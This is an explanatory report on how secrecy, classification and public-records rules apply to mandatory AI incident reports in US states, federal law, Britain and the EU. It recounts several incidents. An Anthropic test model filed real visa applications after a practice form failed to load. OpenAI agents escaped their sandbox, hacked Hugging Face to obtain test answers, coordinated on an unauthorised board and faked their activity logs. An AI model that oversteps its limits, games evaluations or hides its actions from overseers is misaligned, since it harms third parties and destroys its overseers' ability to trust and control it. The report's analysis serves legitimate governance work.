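# Classified and security-sensitive information in mandatory AI incident reporting

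## What AI incident reports contain and who receives them

An AI incident report is a developer's account to a public authority of how one of its AI systems caused serious harm or escaped its control. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that require developers of the most capable systems to file these reports. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) gives the usual reason for making them mandatory: companies know far more than governments about the technology and its risks, and may be reluctant to volunteer bad news.

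A good incident report is sensitive. It may describe an unrepaired flaw or someone else's computer network, and it may record what the company's engineers knew and when. Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that this record could be as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. How much protection a report needs therefore depends on what the law requires developers to include.

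### Kinds of incident

The broadest definitions come from *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance that three US agencies issued in October 2026: the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The guidance uses "super intelligence", the term for AI in US federal documents since an executive order of 29 September 2026. It covers AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own with software tools. A *control incident* occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator has set on the task or the measures that maintain human oversight, whether or not anyone outside the company feels the effects. If an agent obeys a command that a hacker hid in a web page, the resulting action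 counts as instructed, and the agencies do not treat it as the primary cause of a control incident.

An AI system causes a control incident, whereas a *cybersecurity incident* targets a computer system or a body of information. Hoefer illustrates the difference with a case that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed in October 2026. The company was testing whether a model could fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August. Nobody had hacked the model, and the department said its systems were never compromised, so the case looks like a control incident but not a cybersecurity incident.

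The two overlap when an AI agent breaks into another organisation's computers without being told to. This is the awkward case for confidentiality because the developer then knows about, and may have to report, weaknesses in that organisation's network.

The same federal guidance defines a *near-miss* as an occurrence that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

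State law is much narrower. California's statute, SB 53, uses the term *critical safety incident*, and New York and Illinois have copied the definition almost word for word. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI legislation, any of four events qualifies:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers, adjusted in training, that determine its outputs), or alters or removes them, and death or bodily injury results.
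2. A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of a few listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. Only the fourth event on the list can occur without harming anyone, and none of the state laws requires a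 report of a near-miss as such.

The European Union uses the term *serious incident*, which *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) summarises as death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property. The European Commission has said in non-binding guidance that cybersecurity breaches also count.

### Who must report, to whom and by when

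The state reporting duties apply to any "frontier developer", a person or company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. California's law is already in force. New York's governor signed the final amendment to the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives 1 January 2027 as the act's starting date. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. In Europe, Article 55 of the AI Act imposes the duty on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most advanced models on the market. Article 55 sets no reporting deadlines in days. Those come from the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice that providers can use to show compliance.

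| Law | Reportable event | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | 15 days from discovery |
| New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Critical safety incident | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours from determining, or having reason to believe, that one occurred |
| Illinois SB 315 (from 1 January 2027) | Critical safety incident | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General | 72 hours from having reason to believe that one occurred |
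| All three states | Critical safety incident with imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | An appropriate authority, such as the police | 24 hours from discovery |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice | Serious incident | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

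Reporting deadlines run from different moments. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives a developer 72 hours from a formal finding or from when it knows enough to form a reasonable belief, so the developer cannot postpone the deadline by putting off the finding. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same trigger in its engrossed version (the text that the bill's first chamber passed). Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) confirms the 72 hours and the two recipients for the law as enacted. Under the European code, the period runs from the day the provider becomes aware that its model was involved.

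Fischer and Presta note that no federal statute clearly requires AI incident reports, although the White House has demanded since October 2026 that developers disclose incidents immediately.

### What goes into a report

The reporting section of California's SB 53, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, lists four fields for an incident report: the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was associated with internal use of a model. New York has the same four. Illinois's engrossed bill provides for all four in its reporting form, but its sentence on what a developer must disclose lists only the first three. In all three states, a developer that learns more later may amend its report but does not have to.

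European reports contain much more. Under the code, the first report covers the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model and the evidence of its involvement, and the steps the provider has taken or recommends that the authorities take. The provider then sends an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. A final report follows within 60 days of resolution, with a root-cause analysis that includes the inputs and outputs involved, any safeguards that failed, and related patterns such as data on near-misses. After OpenAI reported a different incident, in which its agents took over a dormant German wiki, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters that "incident reports are not just a tick-box" and asked for precision about the measures a company intends to take, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German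 wiki*.

An investigator would want more information than the state forms collect. Arnold and Llerena list questions about how hard the test environment was to escape, what prompts and incentives the models had, how long detection took, and whether earlier incidents should have served as a warning. Honest answers would include several kinds of information that could cause harm if leaked, often to someone other than the company filing the report.

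A description of how an intruder got in shows which safeguard failed, but it also shows others how to repeat the attack, which endangers every organisation with a similar setup. Details of an unpatched weakness in a widely used product put all of that product's customers at risk, most of whom will never have heard of the incident. A list of affected systems mainly endangers their owner, who may still be recovering from the first attack when a second attacker reads it. If the owner is a government department, the people who depend on its services are also at risk.

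Results of capability tests are harder to classify. Officials can use them to judge how worried to be, but criminals can also use them to choose which model to steal or manipulate, and competitors can use them to see how far the developer has got. Details of how a company protects its model weights could help a thief steal them and run the model without safeguards, which could harm anyone. Disclosing personal data, such as names in a stolen database or a user's conversation, harms the people concerned.

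California requires very little of this in a report. A developer could complete the four fields in a paragraph that would do little damage if it leaked but would also be of little help to an investigator. When a legislature requires more detail, the rules about who may read the reports matter more.

### Three audiences

The receiving agency reads a report first. According to its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page, Cal OES runs a portal where developers and members of the public can file confidentially. SB 53 directs the office to restrict reports on the internal use of frontier models to staff with "a specific need to know". The receiving agencies are emergency managers in California and Illinois and a financial regulator in New York, so a detailed technical report may need other readers before anyone can act on it. Arnold and Llerena warn that if reports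 sit in a state agency with limited authority, society bears the burden of reporting but gets little of the benefit.

The second audience is other agencies, the governor, the legislature and the federal government. All three states allow the first recipient to pass reports on. SB 53 also lets Cal OES designate an equivalent federal reporting rule, and a company that follows that rule then counts as complying with the state one. The federal rule need not require a report to California, so the state could end up without a copy. New York avoids this by requiring developers that take the federal route to send the state a copy at the same time.

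Reports are exempt from public-records requests in all three states. The public instead gets an anonymised, aggregated yearly summary, starting in January 2027 in California and a year later in New York.

Victims are not in any of these groups. SB 53's reporting section does not require developers to notify a company whose systems an AI agent has broken into. The federal guidance treats coordination with affected parties as a separate practice from notifying government and informing the public, but the guidance is voluntary.

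### The Hugging Face breach

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models were responsible. It had been measuring their hacking ability in an isolated test environment, with the usual safety filters off. The agents escaped and attacked Hugging Face to get the test answers. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reported that about 1,200 agents found a message board that other agents had set up without permission, and that 700 joined the attack. Under the definitions the federal agencies published three months later, this was a control incident at OpenAI and a cybersecurity incident at Hugging Face.

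OpenAI worked with Hugging Face, which had already detected and stopped the intrusion on its own. It told the vendor about the software flaws that the agents had found, and said it was notifying the owners of other online services where agents had used exposed credentials. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that a spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, adds that OpenAI notified the EU authorities. The AI Office found that disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation.

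California required no report. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said the hack "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies.

The statute supports the officials on three of the four events. The first and third require death or injury, and nobody died or was injured. The second is a closer case because the list of catastrophic conduct includes both an unsupervised cyberattack and an escape from the developer's control, but the incident did not reach the required scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

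On deception, the law excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour itself. This exclusion is narrower than KQED suggested when it reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena argue that a test of hacking skill inside a closed environment was not designed to elicit an attack on a real company. They were less sure that the agents had deceived anyone, because in July the public record did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. It later emerged that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, so the case for a mandatory report is now stronger on this element than it was when Snow testified. The final element, materially increased catastrophic risk, remains the hardest to satisfy, and the statute gives no test for it. Arnold and Llerena seem right to complain more broadly that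 a developer has to settle contested questions about deception and risk, which the report is meant to settle, before it knows whether to file.

The public eventually learned far more than Cal OES would have learned from the four fields. On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page technical account, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). OpenAI set limits on the outside researchers' work. They could examine the period from 7 to 13 July according to Fortune, or from 26 June to 13 July according to Mission Local, but OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May. They also agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or how well it had investigated and repaired the failure. Several questions on Arnold and Llerena's list concern these subjects.

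Some of the details that became public were plainly sensitive. The agents had gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure and reached credentials for several internal systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Such details are dangerous until the company has replaced the credentials and rebuilt the affected systems. An unreleased research model was mainly responsible, and a full account of its abilities would interest rivals and criminals even after those fixes.

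The software flaws lost their secrecy fastest. When OpenAI first wrote about the incident on 21 July, it was still working with the vendor on a patch. A week later, programmer Simon Willison's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) linked to the vendor's public release notes, which listed eight separate vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI. A report filed on 21 July would have needed close protection for its description of the flaws, but that description would have needed much less protection a week later.

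## Classified, controlled and confidential information

Details of the unpatched software flaws that OpenAI's agents exploited in July 2026 were dangerous but almost certainly not classified. In the United States, information is *classified* when an authorised official has formally marked it as damaging to national security if disclosed. Officials may mark only information that the government owns, produced, commissioned or controls, so a private company's account of its own accident normally does not qualify, whatever it contains.

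Several weaker forms of protection may still cover the report. Government secrecy can also extend to private work in a few ways, in one case without any official making a decision.

### The rules for classifying

The rules for classified information are in Executive Order 13526, the White House's *Classified National Security Information* (2009). President Obama signed the order, and it is still in force. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises the classification system from within the National Archives, confirmed this in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (August 2026). A 2025 order, described in ExecutiveGov's *EO Grants Federal Officials Full Access to Unclassified Agency Data*, directed agency heads to check whether they classify too much, but it did not replace the 2009 rules.

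An official may classify information only if four conditions hold:

1. The official has *original classification authority*, the power to make something secret in the first place.
2. The US government owns the information, produced it, had someone else produce it, or controls it.
3. The information belongs to one of eight categories. These include intelligence sources and methods, foreign relations, scientific and technological matters relating to national security, the vulnerabilities of systems and infrastructure, and weapons of mass destruction.
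4. The official concludes that unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

The three levels differ in how much damage the official expects. *Confidential* requires "damage" to national security, *Secret* requires "serious damage" and *Top Secret* requires "exceptionally grave damage". An official who seriously doubts whether to classify information must leave it unclassified, and one who seriously doubts which level applies must choose the lower one.

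Original classification authority belongs to the President, the Vice President, agency heads and other officials whom the President designates, and subordinates to whom they delegate it in writing. Other people can only apply classification decisions that have already been made. For example, an analyst who summarises a Secret document in a new memo must mark the parts that came from it as Secret.

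To read classified information, a person needs a clearance (a favourable decision on eligibility), a signed nondisclosure agreement and a *need to know*, meaning that a specific official duty requires access. Agency heads can waive these requirements in an emergency that involves an imminent threat to life or to the homeland. They must then disclose as little as possible to as few people as possible, and the information stays classified.

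The order also forbids officials from classifying information to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, to spare a person or organisation embarrassment, to restrain competition, or to delay the release of information that needs no protection. They also may not classify basic scientific research that has no clear relation to national security. An agency therefore could not classify an incident report to hide that a developer had ignored warnings. But the ban depends on the official's purpose. If the same report also described a serious weakness in a military network, the agency could legitimately classify that description, even though the secrecy would also benefit the developer.

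Whoever classifies information must set a date or event that ends the classification. The default period is ten years and the usual maximum is 25. For an unpatched software flaw, the event could be the patch's release. Someone with a security clearance who thinks a marking is wrong may challenge it and appeal to an interagency panel, but the Information Security Oversight Office counted more than 1,200 appeals pending before the panel in August 2026.

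### Why a developer's report usually falls outside

OpenAI's July account could plausibly have met two of the conditions. The flaws were vulnerabilities in systems, and an official might have been able to describe the damage from a leak, at least if government networks used the same software. But OpenAI's models had found the flaws during the company's own test, so the government had neither produced nor commissioned the information. No authorised official had decided to classify it either.

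Whether a report becomes classified also depends on who receives it. Staff at Cal OES in California or the Department of Financial Services in New York have no authority to classify anything under the order, so a report filed only with a state stays unclassified.

A report filed with a federal agency is a harder case, since the agency holds a copy and could argue that it controls the information. The White House order does not define control. Its 1995 predecessor defined control as the originating agency's power to regulate access to information, and a company's report does not fit that definition well. The Defense Department's rules for cleared contractors, the National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual, are also narrow. They provide that information a contractor develops independently can be classified only if it incorporates classified material the contractor had already received,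 or if the government first acquires a proprietary interest in it.

Even if an agency classified its copy, the company would not necessarily have to keep its own copy secret. The order's sanctions apply to federal officers and employees and to the government's contractors, licensees, certificate holders and grantees, but not to a developer with no such tie. Most large AI developers have government contracts, but a contract to supply a chatbot to one department does not turn the company's unrelated research into government information.

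Criminal law extends a little beyond classified information. The main disclosure offence in the Espionage Act covers "information relating to the national defense" and does not mention classification. In practice, prosecutors rely heavily on classification to show that the government was keeping the information secret, and this would be difficult to show for a company's own test logs.

Federal reporting will make the question of control more pressing. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and a vice chair of the White House AI task force, will build a system to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). Reports would then go to officials who have the authority to classify information and habitually do so. A developer cannot assume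 that a federal agency's copy will stay unclassified. An agency may classify an undisclosed document even after someone has requested it under the Freedom of Information Act, provided that the usual conditions are met and the agency's head, deputy head or senior classification official takes part in the decision.

### How government secrecy reaches private work

Test results for a private company's AI model most often become classified through a contract. A government agency that pays for a test, or supplies classified material for one, can classify the results.

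A programme of this kind now exists for hacking ability. Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), ordered a classified benchmarking process to measure what AI models can do in cyber operations. The director of the NSA decides which models meet the threshold for "covered frontier models". Developers may volunteer access to these models, under confidentiality and nondisclosure terms, for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part.

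The order lets agencies share assessments with developers in the programme "as appropriate", but a developer that received a classified score for its own model could not repeat it in a report to California. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that "covered frontier model" has no public definition and that the NSA director both sets the standard and applies it, so no outsider can catch errors. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, which already have cleared staff and secure facilities, as independent assessors. That would add a technical check without making the scores public.

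The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises a second worry, that gathering sensitive model details in federal systems gives attackers a target. A central store of incident reports would also be a target, whether or not it is classified.

Executive Order 13526 also covers contractors, licensees, certificate holders and grantees who produce information that they think should be classified but cannot classify themselves. They must protect it as if it were classified and promptly send it to an agency with the relevant expertise and authority, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. That is longer than any of the state reporting deadlines, so a developer might have to report to a state before it knows whether some of the information is classified. Because the state forms are short, the developer could file the date and a plain description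 that omits the doubtful part, then amend the report after the agency decides.

#### Restricted Data

Information about nuclear weapons falls under a separate regime, which applies whether or not the government owns the information. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines *Restricted Data* as all data concerning the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (essentially plutonium and enriched uranium), or the use of that material to produce energy, except data the government has removed from the category. Lawyers call such data "born secret" because it is secret from the moment someone creates it, even if no official has marked it. Executive Order 13526 does not change this regime.

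The best-known test of the idea is *United States v. Progressive*. In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works by Howard Morland, a journalist with no clearance. Morland had based it on public sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants. The government argued that the article still contained Restricted Data and that publishing it would help other countries build the bomb. The magazine replied that the First Amendment barred the government from stopping publication in advance, particularly of something an outsider could work out. In March Robert Warren, a federal judge in Wisconsin, issued a preliminary injunction against publication, reasoning that wrongly ruling for the magazine could contribute to nuclear war. The magazine appealed. In September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by another amateur researcher, Charles Hansen,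 with much of the same information, and the government dropped the case. *The Progressive* published the article that November.

No appeal court has ever ruled on whether the government can enforce the born-secret rule against a private person who never had access to government secrets. The Act's wording is clear, but only one preliminary ruling, from a trial court, supports the rule's constitutionality in such a case. An AI model that combined public physics into a workable weapon design would raise the same problem as Morland's article, except that the company's staff might not know the design existed until they read the logs.

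#### Patents, compilations and exports

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 also applies to private work. The patent office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies, and if an agency concludes that publication would harm national security, the office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent. An order lasts up to a year, and the office can renew it. The inventor may claim compensation. A developer that sought a patent on an automated hacking method could therefore need permission to describe the method in a later incident report. The Act would affect few incident reports, because these orders apply only to inventions in patent applications.

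Officials may also classify a *compilation* of individually unclassified items if it reveals an association or relationship that the separate items do not and that meets the ordinary standards for classification. Suppose six developers each report a minor intrusion. None of the reports would interest a foreign government much, but together they might show that one intelligence service is targeting the suppliers of a particular military system. Officials could therefore classify a federal database of incident reports while each company remained free to publish its own.

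Export controls can restrict a model, or technical information about it, without classifying anything. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 after a US export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic's system card for the models, a 319-page public document on their abilities and safety tests, stayed online even though the government considered the technology sensitive enough to restrict.

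### Protection without classification

*Controlled unclassified information* (CUI) is unclassified government information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to protect. Executive Order 13556 created the system in 2010 to replace inconsistent agency labels such as "For Official Use Only". Its implementing regulation excludes information that a private organisation keeps in its own systems and that did not come from an executive-branch agency or arise from work for one. The original incident report in a developer's files is therefore not CUI, but the copy that a federal agency receives may be. The basic test for access to CUI is a "lawful government purpose", which is broader than need to know.

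Some kinds of CUI have their own, stricter rules. One is *protected critical infrastructure information*, which is security information about infrastructure that a company voluntarily gives the Department of Homeland Security and asks it to protect. CISA, which is part of the department, runs the programme. Information does not qualify if the department used legal power to demand it. A developer's report to California under SB 53 is compulsory, but if the developer also chose to send CISA a copy, that copy could qualify. If Congress made reporting to CISA mandatory, Congress would need to protect the reports some other way.

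*Safeguards Information*, another category, consists of detailed security measures for nuclear material and licensed nuclear plants, such as guard arrangements and alarm layouts. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules bind anyone who acquires it, not only plant operators. If an AI agent broke into a power company's network and copied a plant's security plan, the developer would have to protect the copy in its logs and could not simply attach it to a report.

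A *trade secret* is information that has economic value because other people do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Model weights and training methods are obvious examples. Trade-secret law protects information for its commercial value, regardless of how dangerous it would be to publish, so it covers only some of the sensitive contents of an incident report. For example, a working method for defeating a competitor's safeguards might be very dangerous to publish but have no commercial value to the developer that discovered it.

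The *Traffic Light Protocol* (TLP) is the least formal of these arrangements and the one that security teams use most readily. FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, maintains its labels, which mark how far a recipient may share information. TLP:RED restricts information to the individual recipients. TLP:AMBER allows sharing within the recipient's organisation and with its clients on a need-to-know basis, and TLP:AMBER+STRICT excludes the clients. TLP:GREEN allows sharing within a wider professional community, and TLP:CLEAR allows sharing with anyone. NIST, NSA and CISA marked their October guidance TLP:CLEAR. The labels express the sender's wishes and have no legal force, so an agency that received a TLP:RED report would still need a statutory reason to refuse a public-records request for it.

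| Category | Legal source | Who decides | Who may read | Penalty for leaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classified information | Executive Order 13526 | Officials with original classification authority | Cleared people who have signed a nondisclosure agreement and need to know | Discipline up to dismissal; up to 10 years' prison under the Espionage Act, and more for helping a foreign government |
| Restricted Data | Atomic Energy Act of 1954 | The Act's definition; the Energy Department can release data from it | People with a suitable clearance who need to know | Up to 10 years' prison with reason to believe it will harm the US or help a foreign nation; up to life if that is the aim |
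| Invention under a secrecy order | Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 | Patent office, at a defence agency's request | People whom the order or a permit allows | Up to 2 years' prison; loss of the patent claim |
| Controlled unclassified information | Executive Order 13556 | A law or government-wide policy sets the category; agencies apply it | Anyone with a lawful government purpose, unless a stricter rule applies | None of its own; discipline, contract remedies or another statute's penalty |
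| Protected critical infrastructure information | Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 | CISA, at the submitter's request | Trained officials and contractors who need it | Up to 1 year's prison and dismissal for federal employees |
| Safeguards Information | Atomic Energy Act, section 147 | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | People who need to know and have passed a background check | Civil penalties; prison for wilful violations |
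| Trade secret | Federal and state trade-secret law | The owner, then a court if someone disputes it | People whom the owner or a law allows | Damages; up to 10 years' prison for theft, or 15 to benefit a foreign government; up to 1 year for a federal official who leaks |
| Traffic Light Protocol | None (a FIRST convention) | The sender | Depends on the label | None in law, unless a contract adds one |

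The protections can overlap within one document. A report to a federal agency might contain a trade secret in one paragraph and infrastructure details in the next, and the agency would probably handle the whole file as CUI. Under Executive Order 13526, officials should mark which portions of a document are classified and, where practicable, put a small classified part in a separate addendum so that the rest can go to people without clearances.

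### Britain and the European Union

Britain classifies information as OFFICIAL, SECRET or TOP SECRET. OFFICIAL is the default for nearly everything that government departments create or handle, including material from outside organisations. A developer's report to a British department would therefore be classified on arrival, without any finding that a leak would harm national security. Classification at this level means less than it would in the United States, because OFFICIAL requires only ordinary care. Departments add the marking OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE when they want more. SECRET and TOP SECRET are for information whose loss could, for example, seriously damage military capabilities or cause many deaths.

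British criminal law also covers privately held information more readily than the American classification system does. The National Security Act 2023 makes it an offence, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment, to disclose "protected information" on behalf of a foreign power for a purpose prejudicial to the United Kingdom. Information is protected if access to it is restricted, or would reasonably be expected to be, to protect the country's safety or interests, whether or not the government owns it. Passing trade secrets to a foreign power is a separate offence with a maximum sentence of 14 years.

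The European Union has four classification levels, from RESTREINT UE/EU RESTRICTED up to TRÈS SECRET UE/EU TOP SECRET. The lowest covers information whose disclosure would be "disadvantageous" to the interests of the Union or its members, a weaker test than any in the American system. EU rules list institutions, member states, other countries and international organisations as originators of classified information, but not companies, so a developer's report to the AI Office arrives unclassified. It is still protected, because Article 55 of the AI Act applies the confidentiality duties in Article 78 to what providers submit. Those duties cover trade secrets as well as public and national security.

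### Nuclear-weapons evaluations

The clearest example of private AI work under government secrecy began in April 2024, when specialists from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that looks after US nuclear weapons, started testing Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet by trying to get it to give out information useful for building a weapon. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a leading AI model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

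Claude 3 Sonnet remained unclassified in that environment, and the public continued to use it. But the specialists' questions could be classified, and so could their assessments of its answers, since saying that the model had got a detail of a weapon right would confirm that detail. Firstpost's *Anthropic working with US Department of Energy's nuclear specialists* (2024) reported that Anthropic disclosed no findings from the pilot. In its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic said that it does not publish nuclear results and that NNSA gives it only high-level metrics and guidance. Anthropic therefore knows less than the government about what its model can do in this field.

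Anthropic and NNSA nevertheless found a way to use the secret findings. NNSA wrote a list of warning signs that distinguish conversations about building weapons from those about nuclear power, medicine or policy, at a classification level that it could share with the company. The list was in effect a *sanitised version* of what NNSA's staff knew, with the protected details removed so that more people could read it. Anthropic used it to build a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations automatically. Because Anthropic could not share its users' conversations and NNSA could not share everything it knew, they tested the classifier on hundreds of artificial prompts modelled on NNSA's examples. It caught 94.8% of the prompts about weapons and flagged none of the harmless ones. In real use, however, it flagged some harmless conversations about news from the Middle East.

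Suppose that the classifier misses something and a user obtains a genuine design detail from the public model. Under the Atomic Energy Act's wording, the transcript contains Restricted Data even though no government employee was involved. Anthropic's engineers might not be able to tell, because they would need classified knowledge to recognise that the answer was right. They also could not safely upload the transcript to a state's reporting portal, because computer systems need specific approval to hold such material. NNSA (2026) did not announce the first cloud environment with enterprise-wide authorisation to process Secret Restricted Data until June 2026. It would be sensible for Anthropic to ask NNSA how to send it the transcript, and to tell the state that a safeguard had failed, without quoting the answer.

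### A developer's own bioweapons tests

Biology has no equivalent of Restricted Data. Anthropic's 2025 *System card* for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 reported trials of how much the models helped people trying to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. It also reported tests of the models' virology knowledge and their ability to evade the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders. From these results, the company could not rule out that Opus 4 gave dangerous help, so it released the model with stronger safeguards. The company published all this in the system card but withheld the nuclear results.

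The practice continues with more capable models. Anthropic has published summaries of its safety tests on Claude Sonnet 5.5, which it treats as CB-1, a category in its scheme for chemical and biological capability.

The results fit at least one of the order's subject categories, weapons of mass destruction, and an official could well describe the damage that disclosing a detailed version would do. The ban on classifying basic research would not help a developer much, because a trial of bioweapons assistance clearly relates to national security. The results remain unclassified because a private company produced them for itself. If a federal laboratory had run the same trial on the same model, an official could have classified the results.

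So the developer decides how much to publish. Companies commonly describe a test in general terms and withhold the questions and answers, but they do so for reasons of conscience and liability, not because secrecy law requires it. If an incident later required the developer to report those details, their protection would depend on the receiving agency's confidentiality rules and perhaps on trade-secret law. The largest gap in the American categories is that a developer's most dangerous information may have no legal protection based on the danger it poses.

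### Stolen weights and a suspected foreign service

Suppose a developer discovers that someone has copied the weights of its best model, and its security team suspects a foreign intelligence service. If nobody has been hurt, California does not require a report, but the European code of practice calls for one within five days.

Whether a company's accusation about who was behind an intrusion is classified depends on how the company reached it. If its own staff recognised the intruder's tools from published research, the conclusion is private and unclassified, even if it is diplomatically embarrassing. If an American intelligence agency told a cleared employee who was responsible, the same conclusion is probably classified, because it could reveal an intelligence source or method. The employee must then put the same classification marking on anything that repeats it. If the tip came from an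 ally, then under the executive order on classification, leaking it is also presumed to damage national security.

A company may hold both its own evidence and classified evidence about the same incident. Its security team might suspect an intelligence service based on the company's logs, then receive classified confirmation the next day. The confirmation would not make the earlier suspicion classified, but anyone writing the report afterwards would have to avoid sounding more certain than the logs alone allowed. A dated record of the team's conclusions before the briefing would make it easier to prove that the report went no further than the logs supported.

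Once the report reaches a federal agency, officials can add their own intelligence and classify the resulting assessment. They may also want to hide the company's role. The order allows officials to classify confidential sources under its foreign relations category, and it defines a confidential source as any person or organisation that gives the government information on national security and expects confidentiality. Copying unclassified log entries into a classified file does not make the developer's own copies classified.

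The European report is more difficult. The AI Office would want to know who took the weights, because that affects what the thief might do with them. But under the order, only US agencies can pass American classified information to a foreign government or an international organisation of governments. Unless the US government agreed to the disclosure within the five days, the developer could give the AI Office its own technical evidence and suspicions, but not the classified confirmation.

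## Keeping reports out of public records and publishing redacted versions

A developer's report to a state government is normally unclassified, so classification rules would not stop a newspaper from obtaining it. In the United States, anyone can request a document from a government agency without giving a reason. The agency must release it unless a *public-records exemption*, a legal provision that allows or requires the agency to refuse, applies. California, New York and Illinois each wrote a new exemption into the law that requires the reports. The European Union and the US federal government rely mostly on older exemptions, which officials usually apply document by document.

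### California's exemption

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) exempts three kinds of report from the California Public Records Act: critical safety incident reports submitted to Cal OES, reports on the catastrophic risks of a developer's internal use of its own models, and reports from employees who raise concerns.

The exemption for incident reports lets Cal OES withhold an entire report, including its date, regardless of what it contains. With an ordinary document, a California agency must usually black out the sensitive passages and release the rest. The exemption also never expires, so if a report describes a software flaw that the vendor patches a week later, Cal OES may still refuse to release it in 2046.

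The exemption covers only reports submitted to Cal OES. A police department that received a developer's 24-hour warning of imminent danger would therefore have to rely on the Public Records Act's general protection for investigation files, and Cal OES would need another exemption for emails in which its staff discuss a report. A requester might also argue that the exemption does not cover a report filed out of caution if the event turns out to fall below the legal threshold for a "critical safety incident". A court would probably reject that argument, since accepting it would penalise developers for reporting when in doubt.

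The exemption allows Cal OES to refuse a request for an incident report, but SB 53 does not forbid the office to release one. The rule for internal use is stricter, because Cal OES must take "all necessary precautions" to limit "any reports related to internal use of frontier models" to staff with a specific need to know. "Any reports" seems broad enough to include incident reports as well as routine risk assessments. Developers are asked on the incident form whether the incident was associated with internal use, so their answer may determine how many state employees can read the report. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, so the stricter rule would probably have applied if California had required a report.

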